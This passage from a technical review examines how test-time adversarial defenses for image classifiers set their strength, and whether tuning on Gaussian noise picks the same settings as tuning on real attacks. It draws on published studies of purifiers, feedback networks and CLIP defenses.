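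They had already tested their own defense against one of those attacks, Square Attack, to compare ranges for the random multiplier. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, and 53.0% with multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000. The main results repeat the test with the same ranges and classifier on 1,000 of those images. It is unclear how much the comparison influenced the design, since they kept the uniform distribution even though a very wide normal one lowered the success rate further, to 49.8%. Either way, the Square Attack results give little evidence of how the defense copes with a new attack.

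### Tuning first, then freezing the settings

*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) used different attacks for tuning and testing. Its defense generates a substitute for the received image with a diffusion model, starting from random noise, and adjusts that noise until the substitute closely resembles the received image. The classifier sees only the substitute. Because the diffusion model is trained only on clean images, it should have trouble reproducing the adversarial perturbation. The settings are the numbers of adjustments, starting points and diffusion steps.

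They tuned the values on three attacks: PGD, its single-step predecessor FGSM, and DeepFool, which moves an input toward the nearest boundary between classes. They then fixed the values and ran four more attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Attack | Used for tuning? | Accuracy without defense | Accuracy with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 23.72% | 89.95% |
| PGD | Yes | 5.81% | 95.94% |
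| DeepFool | Yes | 0.95% | 98.16% |
| PGD with averaged gradients | No | 24.57% | 96.46% |
| Square Attack | No | 43.31% | 97.31% |
| AutoAttack | No | 1.26% | 88.09% |
| Elastic Net | No | 0.75% | 95.75% |

Average accuracy with the defense is 94.7% for the tuning attacks and 94.4% for the others. Accuracy on each of the other attacks is high enough that the regret is at most 2.7 points for Square Attack, 3.5 for PGD with averaged gradients, 4.3 for Elastic Net and 11.9 for AutoAttack. Tuning on known attacks therefore did little harm for these attacks on these digits.

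The four later attacks differ in how new they are. One is PGD with a different way of estimating gradients, at the same budget, and AutoAttack is again only partly new. Elastic Net is the furthest from the tuning set because it limits a mixture of the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm. Silva and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier, which is a weaker attacker than one who also knows the defense and its settings. Their FGSM result of 89.95% also appears in their comparison of candidate settings, so the tuning and the final test apparently shared images. Digits are much simpler than photographs, so a wide range of settings may work on them.

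### When a designer may use the budget

Tuning a defense to an attack budget can be legitimate. Robust accuracy is meaningful only relative to a *threat model*, which states what an attacker can do. If a designer promises protection against L∞ changes of up to 8/255, it is reasonable to choose settings that suit that budget.

Dashtbani and colleagues state such a model, in which the attacker sees the scores but not the weights, knows how the defense works, and can send at most 10,000 queries. The limit matters because an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers to cancel the defense's randomness. In one test, repeating queries ten times at each of Square Attack's 1,000 steps raised the attack's success rate from 40.48% to 55.48% when the defense used the narrower range of multipliers. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries could remove the defense's effect.

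But an attacker may use less than the full budget, and many images will have no perturbation at all. A designer who promises protection up to 4/255 needs to use the same setting for attacks at 4/255, attacks at 1/255 and clean images, and should report accuracy on all three. Song and colleagues met this standard on CIFAR-10 by keeping ε_defend at 16, but Xing and colleagues changed the number of steps and so did not meet it.

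A threat model can reasonably fix the norm, the budget, the access and the number of queries, but not the attacker's choice of algorithm. An attacker who can change each value by 8/255 can also run 2,000 steps of PGD instead of 20, or switch to a different attack. Tuning a defense with knowledge of the budget is therefore easier to justify than tuning it on results against one particular attack. Tuning on Gaussian noise doesn't depend on an attack algorithm, but a designer who sets σ to match ε is still using the budget.

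## How settings are chosen on Gaussian noise

To choose a strength setting on noise, a designer uses noisy images as the proxy q and otherwise follows the usual rules for tuning on held-out data.

1. Set aside labelled clean images that neither the classifier nor the defense trained on and that won't appear in the final test.
2. Add Gaussian noise to each image at one or more noise levels σ. Save the noisy copies, so that every candidate setting faces the same noise.
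3. Run the defended classifier on the noisy copies and the clean originals at each candidate setting.
4. Discard any setting whose clean accuracy is below the floor c.
5. Among the remaining settings, pick the one with the best score on the noisy copies.
6. Freeze that setting before running any attack.

The third step takes little compute when the setting is a number of iterations. A run of 500 iterations includes every shorter run, so the designer can classify the intermediate images and get the whole curve from it. Other settings need a separate run for each value, and the number of candidates multiplies when a defense has several settings. In *A Provable Energy-Guided Test-Time Defense*, Mirza, D’Orazio and colleagues (2026) propose a defense that nudges an image to lower its "energy", a score that falls as the classifier's raw class scores rise. The defense has a step size, a number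 of steps and a limit on the total change, so trying ten values of each would mean 1,000 candidates. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, one step of a particular size makes a two-class classifier output the right label. But the formula for that size uses the gradient for the true class, which isn't known in deployment, so the designer still has to find a value some other way.

Few published studies use the noise procedure. A 2020 study used noise to choose the number of test-time iterations, then tested the defense against attacks. Two 2021 studies tuned a related kind of network on noise but attacked networks with other settings, and a study first posted in 2024 used noise to screen settings that apply during training. Together, these studies show that a setting chosen on noise can work against some transfer attacks. They don't show that this procedure finds the best setting,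 and none of them tests a noise-chosen test-time setting against an adaptive attack.

### Stopping where the noise curve goes flat

The 2020 study is Li, Zeng and colleagues (2020), *Online Alternate Generator against Adversarial Attacks*. Their defense does not clean the received image. It starts from a blank image and builds a replacement, which the classifier sees instead. A small network F, with random weights at the start, gives any image a score, and the defense alternates between two kinds of update:

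- *Image updates* change the replacement image I to raise its score, and add fresh noise each time: I ← I − (η²/2) · (I − ∇F(I)) + η · noise, where η sets the size of both the step and the noise.
- *Network updates* change the weights of F so that it scores the received image higher and the replacement lower.

Over many rounds, the replacement becomes more like the received image. The added noise makes fine detail hard to reproduce, which should keep the adversarial perturbation out of the replacement.

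The setting chosen on noise is the number of network updates, which works in the opposite direction from the strength of an ordinary purifier. With too few updates, the replacement image is too crude to classify. More updates bring it closer to the received image, and in principle it could start to copy the perturbation too.

Li and colleagues tuned the number of updates on Oxford Flower-17, a set of photographs of 17 kinds of flowers. They made three altered versions of the training images, one with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, one with FGSM and one with IGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. They ran the defense on all three versions and had the classifier label the replacement images after different numbers of updates. The three accuracy curves had nearly the same shape and flattened after about 200 updates. Li and colleagues concluded that the Gaussian curve alone is enough to choose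 the number. They apparently used 300 updates in the flower tests, and they chose 600 for ImageNet in the same way.

This agreement between noise and attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. The curves may flatten at 200 updates because the defense needs that many to produce a recognisable flower, whatever has been added to the photograph. Unaltered photographs might give the same number, which would mean the noise wasn't needed to choose it, but the comparison doesn't include a curve for them.

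The final tests used four attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack, in the last row, searches for a small perturbation that changes the label.

| Attack | Compared with noise during tuning? | ImageNet accuracy, without → with defense | Flower accuracy, without → with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes, on flowers | 8.35% → 49.10% | 27.65% → 76.76% |
| IGSM | Yes, on flowers | 0.05% → 75.25% | 7.35% → 87.35% |
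| MI-FGSM | No | 0.30% → 55.90% | 0.59% → 73.82% |
| Carlini–Wagner | No | 0.00% → 77.95% | 0.00% → 84.41% |

The defense beat six others in all eight comparisons, by 2.4 to 7.6 points. It lowered accuracy on unattacked flower images from 97.06% to 92.06%. When Li and colleagues placed it in front of three other flower classifiers, accuracy against IGSM stayed between 80% and 91%.

These results show that the chosen settings work, but not that they are close to the best. The accuracies in the table show only that the selection regret against MI-FGSM is at most 26 points on flowers and 44 on ImageNet. Narrowing these bounds would require the test accuracy at other numbers of updates. All four attacks are also transfer attacks, since the attacker knew the classifier and its weights but not the defense.

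Li and colleagues say that their settings need no tuning on adversarial examples. That is true of the number of network updates, but probably not of the number of image updates per network update or the size of the network's filters. They compared 10, 20, 30 and 40 image updates, and four filter sizes. The accuracy at the values they chose was 87.35%, the same as the table's figure for IGSM on flowers, so they seem to have made these comparisons on the attacked test images. This probably did little harm. The flower percentages fit a test set of 340 images, so the best and worst numbers of image updates would differ by only two correctly classified images, and the best and worst filter sizes by seven.

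### How much noise to add

Li and colleagues don't explain why they used σ = 0.25. If their pixel values run from 0 to 1, this noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness levels, while FGSM and IGSM could change each value by at most 6. In that case, the tuning noise was more than ten times as long as the longest perturbation those attacks could make. The noise would be much milder if σ were measured after dividing pixel values by their standard deviation, which many classifiers do first.

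A designer can choose σ by raising it until the undefended classifier's accuracy drops to some chosen level, such as half its clean accuracy. If the noise is too light, almost every image is still classified correctly, so all the settings score about the same. They also score about the same if the noise is too heavy, because no setting can recover the images. The designer could instead match the length of the noise vector to the attack budget, but then the budget would influence the setting.

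The noise level σ can also be computed from the images. *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) divides the median distance between pairs of images by √d, which gives σ = 0.25 for CIFAR-10. The paper uses this value for the noise its purifier injects, not for tuning. It would be a strange choice for tuning, because Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so the noise would be as long as the distance between two typical images. On CIFAR-10 that is about 13.9, eight times the length of the longest perturbation allowed by an L∞ budget of 8/255.

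The choice of σ can reverse the result. Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021), in *Predify*, add feedback to trained image classifiers, following a theory from neuroscience called *predictive coding*. In an ordinary classifier, each layer passes its activity up to the next. In theirs, each stage also predicts the activity of the stage below, and the network then updates itself for several rounds. In each round, a stage's new activity is

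f · (input from below) + b · (prediction from above) + (1 − f − b) · (old activity) − a · (gradient of its prediction error).

The last term makes the stage's own prediction more accurate. The strength settings are the weights f, b and a, and the number of rounds. Choksi and colleagues started with f = 0.8, b = 0.1 and a = 0.01 at every stage, and measured accuracy on noisy ImageNet images before any updates and after 15 rounds.

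| Noise level σ | VGG16, 0 rounds | VGG16, 15 rounds | EfficientNetB0, 0 rounds | EfficientNetB0, 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 71.63% | 71.47% | 77.29% | 75.35% |
| 0.50 | 35.61% | 38.59% | 57.66% | 56.24% |
| 0.75 | 16.69% | 18.46% | 37.11% | 41.05% |
| 1.00 | 5.59% | 7.05% | 17.03% | 23.59% |

A designer choosing between 0 and 15 rounds of feedback for EfficientNetB0 would turn it off at σ = 0.50, where 15 rounds lower accuracy by 1.42 points, and keep it on at σ = 0.75, where they raise it by 3.94 points. For VGG16, accuracy is higher with 15 rounds at all three noise levels.

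Whether a designer uses the feedback can also depend on the clean-accuracy floor. Fifteen rounds lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images by 1.94 points. A designer who allows a loss of one point would reject the feedback at every σ, but one who requires only 90% of the original clean accuracy would accept it.

### One level or several

The best setting depends on the noise level it is tuned for. In *On the role of feedback in visual processing*, Alamia, Choksi and colleagues (2021) tuned networks separately for each type and level of noise. They froze the trained weights and adjusted only the few numbers that balance the terms of the update. They used Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for a small three-layer network, and at five levels from 0.5 to 1.5 for EfficientNetB0. In both networks, heavier noise led to a larger weight on feedback. Choosing a single σ therefore partly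 means guessing how noisy the inputs will be.

Testing at several noise levels reduces reliance on a single guess about the noise strength, but the designer must then decide how to combine the scores. In an equal average over the three noisy rows of the table, EfficientNetB0 scores 3.0 points higher with 15 rounds than with 0, even though 0 rounds is better at σ = 0.50. Heavy noise tends to dominate such an average because a defense has more errors to correct there. A designer who expects mostly light damage could give the lighter levels more weight.

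Tuning on more levels of Gaussian noise doesn't account for other kinds of damage. Choksi and colleagues report that feedback always made ResNets, another family of classifiers, more robust to noise when they tuned the settings separately for each type, but they had trouble finding one group of settings that worked for all types. If a setting tuned on one type of random noise can fail on another, a designer has less reason to expect it to work against an attack.

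### What to score, and what to do with a tie

Accuracy is the obvious score because the designer ultimately cares about accuracy under attack, but it is a coarse measure. On 2,000 images, its standard error can reach 1.1 percentage points. Prakash and colleagues searched for their settings on 300 held-out images, where an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about two points. Running every setting on the same noisy images makes the differences between settings more reliable, but small differences can still be due to chance.

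Choksi et al. and Alamia et al. instead used cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. This loss can change even when no predicted label does. It also has a gradient with respect to the settings, so Alamia et al. could tune them by gradient descent without a list of candidates.

The setting with the lowest loss can classify fewer images correctly than another setting. Suppose a two-class classifier is tested on two images. Setting A gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, and setting B gives them 0.55 and 0.55. A has the lower loss, 0.51 compared with 0.60, but it labels only one image correctly, while B labels both correctly. A designer who tunes on loss should check accuracy before freezing the setting.

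Both studies also averaged the loss over several rounds of updates. This favors settings that help early, which may not be the best settings for the fourth round. If the deployed network gives its answer only after the last round, settings should be scored on the loss from that round alone.

Ties between settings are common, and Li and colleagues' curves are an extreme case. After about 200 updates, their results on noise give no reason to prefer 200 to any larger number. They broke the tie by running time, since their defense takes about 30 seconds per image. Nan and colleagues faced a similar choice between 200 and 500 iterations against patches. A reasonable rule is to take the fastest setting whose score is within sampling error of the best.

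For an ordinary purifier, though, two settings that tie on noise may perform differently under attack. The designer can't tell from the noise scores whether the weaker setting would under-correct or the stronger one over-correct, and so has to decide which error is worse. It is better to write the tie-breaking rule before looking at any attack results, because a rule written afterwards could make the choice of setting depend on them.

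### Settings tuned on noise, attacks run with other settings

Choksi and colleagues tuned their networks because the starting values gave disappointing results on ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and several kinds of random noise, at five levels of severity. With those values, the feedback reduced errors on four noise corruptions but did not improve the average over all 19.

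They then searched for new values of f and b at each of VGG16's five stages, keeping a at zero during the search. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to 2,000 images and chose the values with the lowest average cross-entropy over four rounds. The chosen f rose from 0.2 at the lowest stage to 0.6 at the highest, so every stage gave less weight to the input from below than before. For EfficientNetB0, they tuned each of eight stages separately on 4,050 images and then combined the results, which assumes that the best values for one stage don't depend on the others. Their appendix gives the noise level for this network as 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another.

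The tuned settings lowered the average error over the 19 corruptions for both networks. Tuning on Gaussian noise therefore helped with other kinds of damage, at least on average. Some of the improvement may come from Gaussian noise itself and three similar corruptions, which are among the 19.

None of those corruptions is adversarial, and the attack experiments used the original values. Choksi and colleagues took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly in every round and used PGD and a similar iterative method to push each image towards a particular wrong class. They also ran HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the network's labels, on 100 images. Attacks generally succeeded less often after more rounds of feedback, with a few reversals. These results are evidence that feedback can help against attacks, but they don't show whether tuning on noise helps, because noise was not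 used to set f, b and a for those networks.

Alamia and colleagues also set the values by hand for their attack tests on the small three-layer network. They measured the median perturbation size needed to fool the network, which was larger with more feedback. This is consistent with the noise results, where the weight on feedback grew with the noise level.

Tuning on noise raised the weight on prediction errors, a in the formula above, as the noise got heavier. But under attack, a network that used only the error term was about as easy to fool as one with no updates, and adding the term to a network with feedback made that network slightly easier to fool. Alamia and colleagues suggest that the error term emphasises the perturbation, which the feedback never learned to account for.

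A designer who followed the noise results would raise both weights, but the attack results support raising only one. It is unknown how much raising both would reduce accuracy, because the attack tests set the error weight by hand to 0, 1 or 2, and the values learned on noise might be small enough to do little harm.

### Using noise only to rule settings out

A more modest use of noise is to discard bad settings and leave the final choice to a stronger test. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid, 2024) describes a rule for doing this, though for a method that acts during training. The method adds a penalty to the training loss that pushes the network to represent two images similarly only if their pixels are strongly correlated. Its two settings are the weight of the penalty and the correlation above which a pair counts as similar. The trained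 network runs like any other classifier, so there is no iteration count or other test-time strength to choose.

Their rule compares a network trained with the penalty to one trained without it, and a pair of settings passes if it meets two conditions:

- accuracy on clean images is at least 90% of the ordinary network's accuracy;
- accuracy on distorted images is higher than the ordinary network's.

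The 90% is relative to the ordinary network's clean accuracy, so if that accuracy is 80%, the floor is 72%. The user can choose a different percentage. The second condition accepts any improvement, however small, so it shows which settings help but doesn't rank them.

To see whether the type of distortion matters, they plotted both ratios for many pairs of settings under random noise and under FGSM perturbations computed on the ordinary network. The trends tended to be similar for both distortions. They conclude that a quick test on Gaussian noise is often sufficient to screen settings before more computationally demanding robustness tests. They call these experiments limited and say they did not search the settings extensively.

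Two of their other results show that a defense can pass a screen based on Gaussian noise and still fail against an attack, so tests against actual attacks are still necessary. An earlier version of the penalty used the raw pixel correlations, without a cut-off. It made the network somewhat more robust to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, which starts with a large perturbation and gradually shrinks it, but not to the transferred FGSM perturbations. The final version helped against all three, but not against SimBA, an attack that changes the image in small random steps and keeps the changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label.

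## In what ways noisy inputs resemble adversarial ones

Noisy and attacked images can resemble each other in three ways:

- The *perturbations* may be alike, for instance in their length, direction or frequency content.
- The *network's responses* may be alike, so that noise and attacks change its internal activations in similar ways.
- The *best settings* may be alike, so that the strength that works best on noise also works best under attack.

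Tuning on noise only requires that the setting that works best on noise also works best on attacks. This is more likely when noise and attacks change the input or affect the model in similar ways, but such similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient. In Li and colleagues' flower tests, the noise and attack curves flattened after the same number of updates, even though the noise perturbations were probably much larger than the attacks.

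### Equal length, different direction

On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, and an L∞ attack at 8/255 can be equally long. The two differ in how much of that length points in a direction that changes the label.

Take any fixed direction in the space of images, written as a vector u of length 1. The component of the noise n along u is

u · n = u₁n₁ + u₂n₂ + … + u_d n_d.

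The values nᵢ are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance σ², so the noise's component along u is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance σ²(u₁² + … + u_d²). This variance equals σ² because u has length 1. The component is therefore typically about σ, or 0.031, regardless of the direction of u or the number of dimensions. The whole noise vector is √3,072, or about 55, times as long.

An attacker can do much better than random noise. Suppose a two-class classifier computes a score w · x + b and picks the label from its sign. The score changes fastest in the direction of w. An L∞ attacker moves every input value by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so the perturbation has a component of ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ in that direction, where ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ are the L1 and L2 norms of w.

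| Perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image | L2 length | Component in the direction of w |
|---|---|---|
| Attack at 8/255, all weights equally large | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| Attack at 8/255, weights drawn from a normal distribution | 1.74 | 1.39 |
| Attack at 8/255, only one weight above zero | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 8/255 | 1.74 | typically 0.03 |

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, prove that for a linear classifier with weights w, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ determines how much larger random noise must be than an attack to change the classification. If the noise is uniform within an L∞ limit, that limit must be roughly ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times the size of the smallest successful L∞ attack. In their extreme example, only one weight is non-zero, so the classifier depends on a single input value. The attacker then has no better direction to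 find, and noise is about as dangerous as an attack.

In a more typical case, an image lies 0.5 from the *decision boundary*, the surface where the classifier's label changes. An attack of length 0.5 in the right direction reaches it. Noise with σ = 8/255 is more than three times as long, but its component in that direction would have to be 16 times its typical size to cross the boundary, which effectively never happens. For noise to change the label 16% of the time, σ would have to equal the distance, 0.5. Such noise has a length of 27.7 and a standard deviation of about 128 brightness levels, which is enough to ruin the picture.

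*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Frossard and Fawzi, 2015) showed that, for linear classifiers, random noise must be about √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the prediction, where d is the input dimension. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this result to neural networks whose decision boundaries curve little near the image.

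Fawzi and colleagues also studied cases between random noise and adversarial perturbations. They searched a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Its length should be about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. When m is 1% of d, which is about 31 dimensions on CIFAR-10, that is only ten times the minimum. In tests on three networks and three datasets, with m as low as 1% of d, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the prediction.

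An attacker can therefore let 99% of the directions be chosen at random and still fool the classifier with a fairly short perturbation. It is hard to predict a perturbation's effect from how random it looks.

Changing the shape of Gaussian noise usually has little effect on how large it must be to change a classifier's label. For noise with covariance matrix Σ, scaled to a total variance of 1, Franceschi and colleagues show that the factor √d becomes roughly ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂. This stays close to √d unless the noise is unusually strong or weak in the direction of w. They tested the prediction on 30,000 ImageNet images by adding noise only to the bright pixels and scaling it up until VGG-19 changed its label 15% of the time. The noise was mostly between half and twice √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, and longer for some images with large bright areas.

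Noise of the same length as the attack is therefore a much easier test, and a weak defense, or no defense, can score best on it. If the designer instead raises σ until noise causes as many errors as the attack, the defense must repair heavy visible damage that attacked images don't have, and the setting that works best on this noise may be too strong for attacked images. Errors on noise still give some information about attacks, because in the linear example they become more frequent as the boundary gets closer.

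### Frequency content

An image is a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. Low frequencies describe gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies describe differences between neighbouring pixels. Gaussian noise has the same expected strength at every frequency because its values are independent from pixel to pixel.

Adversarial perturbations are spread less evenly across frequencies than Gaussian noise. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) plotted the spectra of common attacks in *MANI-Pure* and found that the perturbations are concentrated in high frequencies. The distribution also differed considerably from one attack to another.

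Like a high-frequency attack, Gaussian noise has most of its energy at high frequencies, because a two-dimensional image has many more high-frequency patterns than low-frequency ones. The share is about 80% if "high" means above half the highest frequency that a row of pixels can hold. A smoothing filter would therefore remove most of the noise as well as most of the attack.

Huang and colleagues also modified the Gaussian noise that purifiers such as DiffPure inject. They multiplied the noise at each pixel by a weight, computed from the received image's spectrum to emphasise the frequencies where the image is weak. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far each kind of noise was from adversarial noise. The divergence was 0.4988 for ordinary Gaussian noise and 0.1628 for the weighted noise.

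The improvement probably comes from something other than a better match in frequency, such as where in the picture the noise is strong. Weighting independent random numbers pixel by pixel leaves them independent, so the weighted noise still has the same expected strength at every frequency.

Huang and colleagues added the weighted noise to four purifiers and measured clean accuracy and robust accuracy against three L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. All 16 figures rose, by 0.2 to 4.1 points. Each test used 512 images, so a gain of 0.2 points is a single image, but 16 rises out of 16 are unlikely to be chance. The experiment tested noise inside a defense, so it doesn't show which noise is best for tuning one.

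Differences in frequency between noise and attacks should matter most for defenses that treat frequencies differently, such as blurring. Gaussian noise has a low-frequency part that only a heavy blur can remove, and a heavy blur also removes detail from the picture. An attack with little low-frequency content would need less blurring, so a blur tuned on Gaussian noise may be too strong, by an amount that depends on the attack. A designer could shape the test noise to match one attack's spectrum, but that attack would then no longer count as unseen.

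### The response inside the network

A perturbation that barely affects one network can badly disrupt another, so the comparison also has to look at the network's activations.

In *NoiseCAM*, Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023) made two altered versions of ImageNet images, one with an adversarial perturbation and one with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. For each layer of the VGG-16 classifier, they computed a heatmap of the image regions that most influenced the classification and compared it with the original image's heatmap.

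Noise and attacks both changed the heatmaps, generally more in the deeper layers. The attacks changed them more, and the noise rarely changed the label. Noise with the same mean and standard deviation as an attack's perturbation also has about the same length, so the result fits the projection calculation. The only attack method tested was DLFuzz, which may exaggerate the difference in the heatmaps because it is designed to activate extra neurons as well as cause an error.

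Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, found a closer resemblance. They were studying whether noise inside a network, like the variability of neurons in the brain, can make it more robust. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST.
2. Show it clean and altered versions of the training images, and record how the alteration changes the activations of one early layer.
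3. Compute the covariance of these changes, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which ones vary together.
4. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, scaled to a fixed average variance, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

The direction of the injected noise strongly affects accuracy. Against AutoPGD, the self-adjusting PGD used in AutoAttack, accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.10 was 54% when the noise had the measured covariance and 26% when it was equally strong but had no preferred direction.

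The altered images in step 2 can be attacked images or images with Gaussian noise. Preble and colleagues tried both and tested the resulting networks against AutoPGD.

| Images used to shape the injected noise | Accuracy at a budget of 0.04 | Accuracy at a budget of 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked with AutoPGD | 72% | 25% |
| Gaussian noise | 69% | 33% |

Setting the defense's strength on Gaussian noise worked slightly worse than setting it on the attack at the small budget, and better at the large one. At large budgets, setting it on Square Attack gave notably lower accuracy against gradient-based attacks than setting it on Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise was less useful when the network had to withstand Square Attack itself.

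Few other kinds of image damage could replace known attacks for setting the defense's strength. Setting it on images with snow or scattered black and white pixels gave some protection, but alterations such as blurring and rotation gave little or none. The benefit is therefore specific to noise rather than common to all altered images.

This is the best evidence here that a network can respond to noise and attacks in similar ways. A perturbation with no preferred direction in the image can acquire one inside the network, because the early layers amplify some patterns more than others. But the evidence concerns only the shape of the response, because step 4 rescales the noise to a fixed strength, which removes the difference in size between the network's responses to noise and to an attack.

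In the same experiments, the best strength differed between adversarial and non-adversarial inputs. Raising the average variance of the injected noise from 0.5 to 2.0 increased accuracy against AutoPGD at a budget of 0.10 from 45% to 55%, but reduced accuracy against motion blur from 70% to 64%. Preble and colleagues report that lower variances tend to suit non-adversarial alterations, including Gaussian noise, and they used 0.5 for that group in their main comparison. If 0.5 is also the better value for noisy images, a designer who tuned on them might find the right shape for the injected noise but would set its variance too low and lose ten points of accuracy against AutoPGD.

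### Adding noise to an attacked image

Many test-time defenses start by adding noise to the image, so a noisy image used as a proxy for an attacked one should react to added noise in the same way. The evidence suggests that the two react differently in CLIP.

The counterattack defense of Xing and colleagues relies on a little noise moving the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one. In *Beyond False Stability*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured *drift*, the distance an image's embedding moves when noise is added to the image, for clean images and for images attacked with 100 steps of PGD. Attacked images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise but much more under strong noise. This reversal appeared with uniform and Gaussian noise, at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and with strong changes to the image's colours or geometry.

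Malik, Naseer and Khan suggest that an attack places the embedding in a small, fragile region. Weak noise leaves it there, but strong noise pushes it out and back towards the embeddings of clean images.

The accuracy results fit this explanation. On eight datasets, CLIP labelled 76.1% of clean images correctly and 0.01% of images attacked at 4/255. Adding uniform noise of up to 4/255, the same size as the attack, gave no effective protection. Adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 raised accuracy on attacked images to 60.5%, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.12 raised it to 60.4%. The stronger uniform noise lowered accuracy on clean images to roughly 65%.

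If the classifier were linear, noise would return fewer than half of the attacked images to the correct side of the boundary, because noise is as likely to push an image further past a flat boundary as to push it back. A recovery rate above 60% therefore implies that the boundary near attacked images is far from flat. The √d rule assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around a clean image, so it may be of little use for predicting what happens once an attack has moved the image.

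For a defense that only adds noise, this difference makes Gaussian-noised images useless as a proxy. Suppose the strength setting is the standard deviation s of the added noise, and the designer tunes it on images that already have noise of level σ. Two independent Gaussian noises combine into one with standard deviation

√(σ² + s²).

Apart from clipping pixel values to the allowed range, the defended accuracy on the proxy is the classifier's accuracy on clean images with this larger amount of noise. That accuracy falls as s grows, so the designer would choose s = 0 for any σ. In the CLIP experiment, accuracy under attack is 0.01% at s = 0 and 60.4% at s = 0.12. The selection regret is therefore at least 60 points, provided s = 0.12 meets the designer's minimum clean accuracy.

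A purifier that also removes noise may do better. As the added noise grows, the embeddings of attacked images approach those of clean images with the same amount of noise. If this holds for other classifiers, noisy clean images could be a reasonable proxy for tuning the denoising step of a defense such as DiffPure. They would still be a poor proxy for choosing how much noise the defense should add first, because that depends on how much noise is needed to disrupt the attack.

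The difference between clean and attacked images also depends on the model. In two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, Malik, Naseer and Khan found almost the same drift for both kinds of image, and adding noise didn't meaningfully improve accuracy under attack. A noise level chosen for ordinary CLIP may therefore not suit an adversarially trained version.

### A common direction back

Attacked images also differ from clean ones in the direction their embeddings move when the images are altered. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, made 31 altered copies of each image using crops, compression, Gaussian noise, blurring and other transformations. They kept the 16 embeddings that gave CLIP's most certain predictions and compared them with the embedding of the received image. The copies' embeddings scatter around the original if the image is clean,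 but nearly all move in the same direction if it has been attacked.

This shared direction points back towards the clean image and the correct class. On five datasets, its cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was between 0.94 and 0.96 with the direction to the clean image's embedding, and between 0.89 and 0.93 with the direction to the centre of the correct class.

Directional Bias-guided Defense moves the embedding along this direction. The strength λ sets how far it moves, as a multiple of the distance from the original embedding to the average of the altered ones. Robust accuracy over 15 datasets and three attack settings was 34.8% at λ = 1, which uses the average itself, and 92.1% at λ = 2.5. The complete defense applies the larger shift only when the embeddings are strongly aligned in one direction, which keeps clean accuracy at 61.2%.

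Robust accuracy is higher than clean accuracy because the attacks contain information about the correct label. PGD uses that label to decide which way to push the image, so reversing the push can reveal the label even for an image that CLIP would normally get wrong. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving PGD the label that CLIP predicts for the clean image instead of the true label. Robust accuracy on six datasets was then 66.8%, close to the clean accuracy of 67.5%.

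Gaussian noise contains no information about the correct class, because it is drawn without using the label. A noisy image may still show some common movement, since blurring and compression remove part of the noise, but there is no reason to expect this movement to point towards the correct class as strongly as it does for an adversarial image. A large shift could therefore reduce accuracy on noisy images, as it does on clean ones. When Liu and colleagues used Gaussian noise as the only transformation and applied the large shift to every image, robust accuracy was 85.5% but clean accuracy fell from 60.6% to 36.1%.

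λ was not tuned on noisy images. If noisy images respond as clean ones do, a designer who tuned on them would choose a small λ, and choosing 1 instead of 2.5 would lose 57 points under attack. All these CLIP experiments used attackers who didn't know about the defense, and the best λ could be different against one who did.

The CLIP results are compatible with the success of Gaussian noise in Preble and colleagues' experiments, because a covariance computed over many images doesn't show which way each image moved. If an attack pushes half the images to the left and half to the right, the overall covariance is the same as for noise that scatters every image equally to both sides. A defense that adds random variation to a layer can use that covariance, so noisy images may be a good substitute for attacked ones. But a defense that has to reverse each image's shift depends on the direction of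 that shift, which Gaussian noise can't reproduce.

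## When noise and attacks favour the same setting

Noise is a useful proxy for an attack if the two have *rank agreement*, meaning that the candidate settings rank in the same order of accuracy under both. Suppose a defense has three settings, with accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80% on noisy images and 50%, 45% and 20% under attack. Accuracy is much lower under attack, but a designer who picks the best setting on noise also gets the best one under attack. The selection regret would still be zero if the second and third settings swapped places under attack, because only the best setting has to match.

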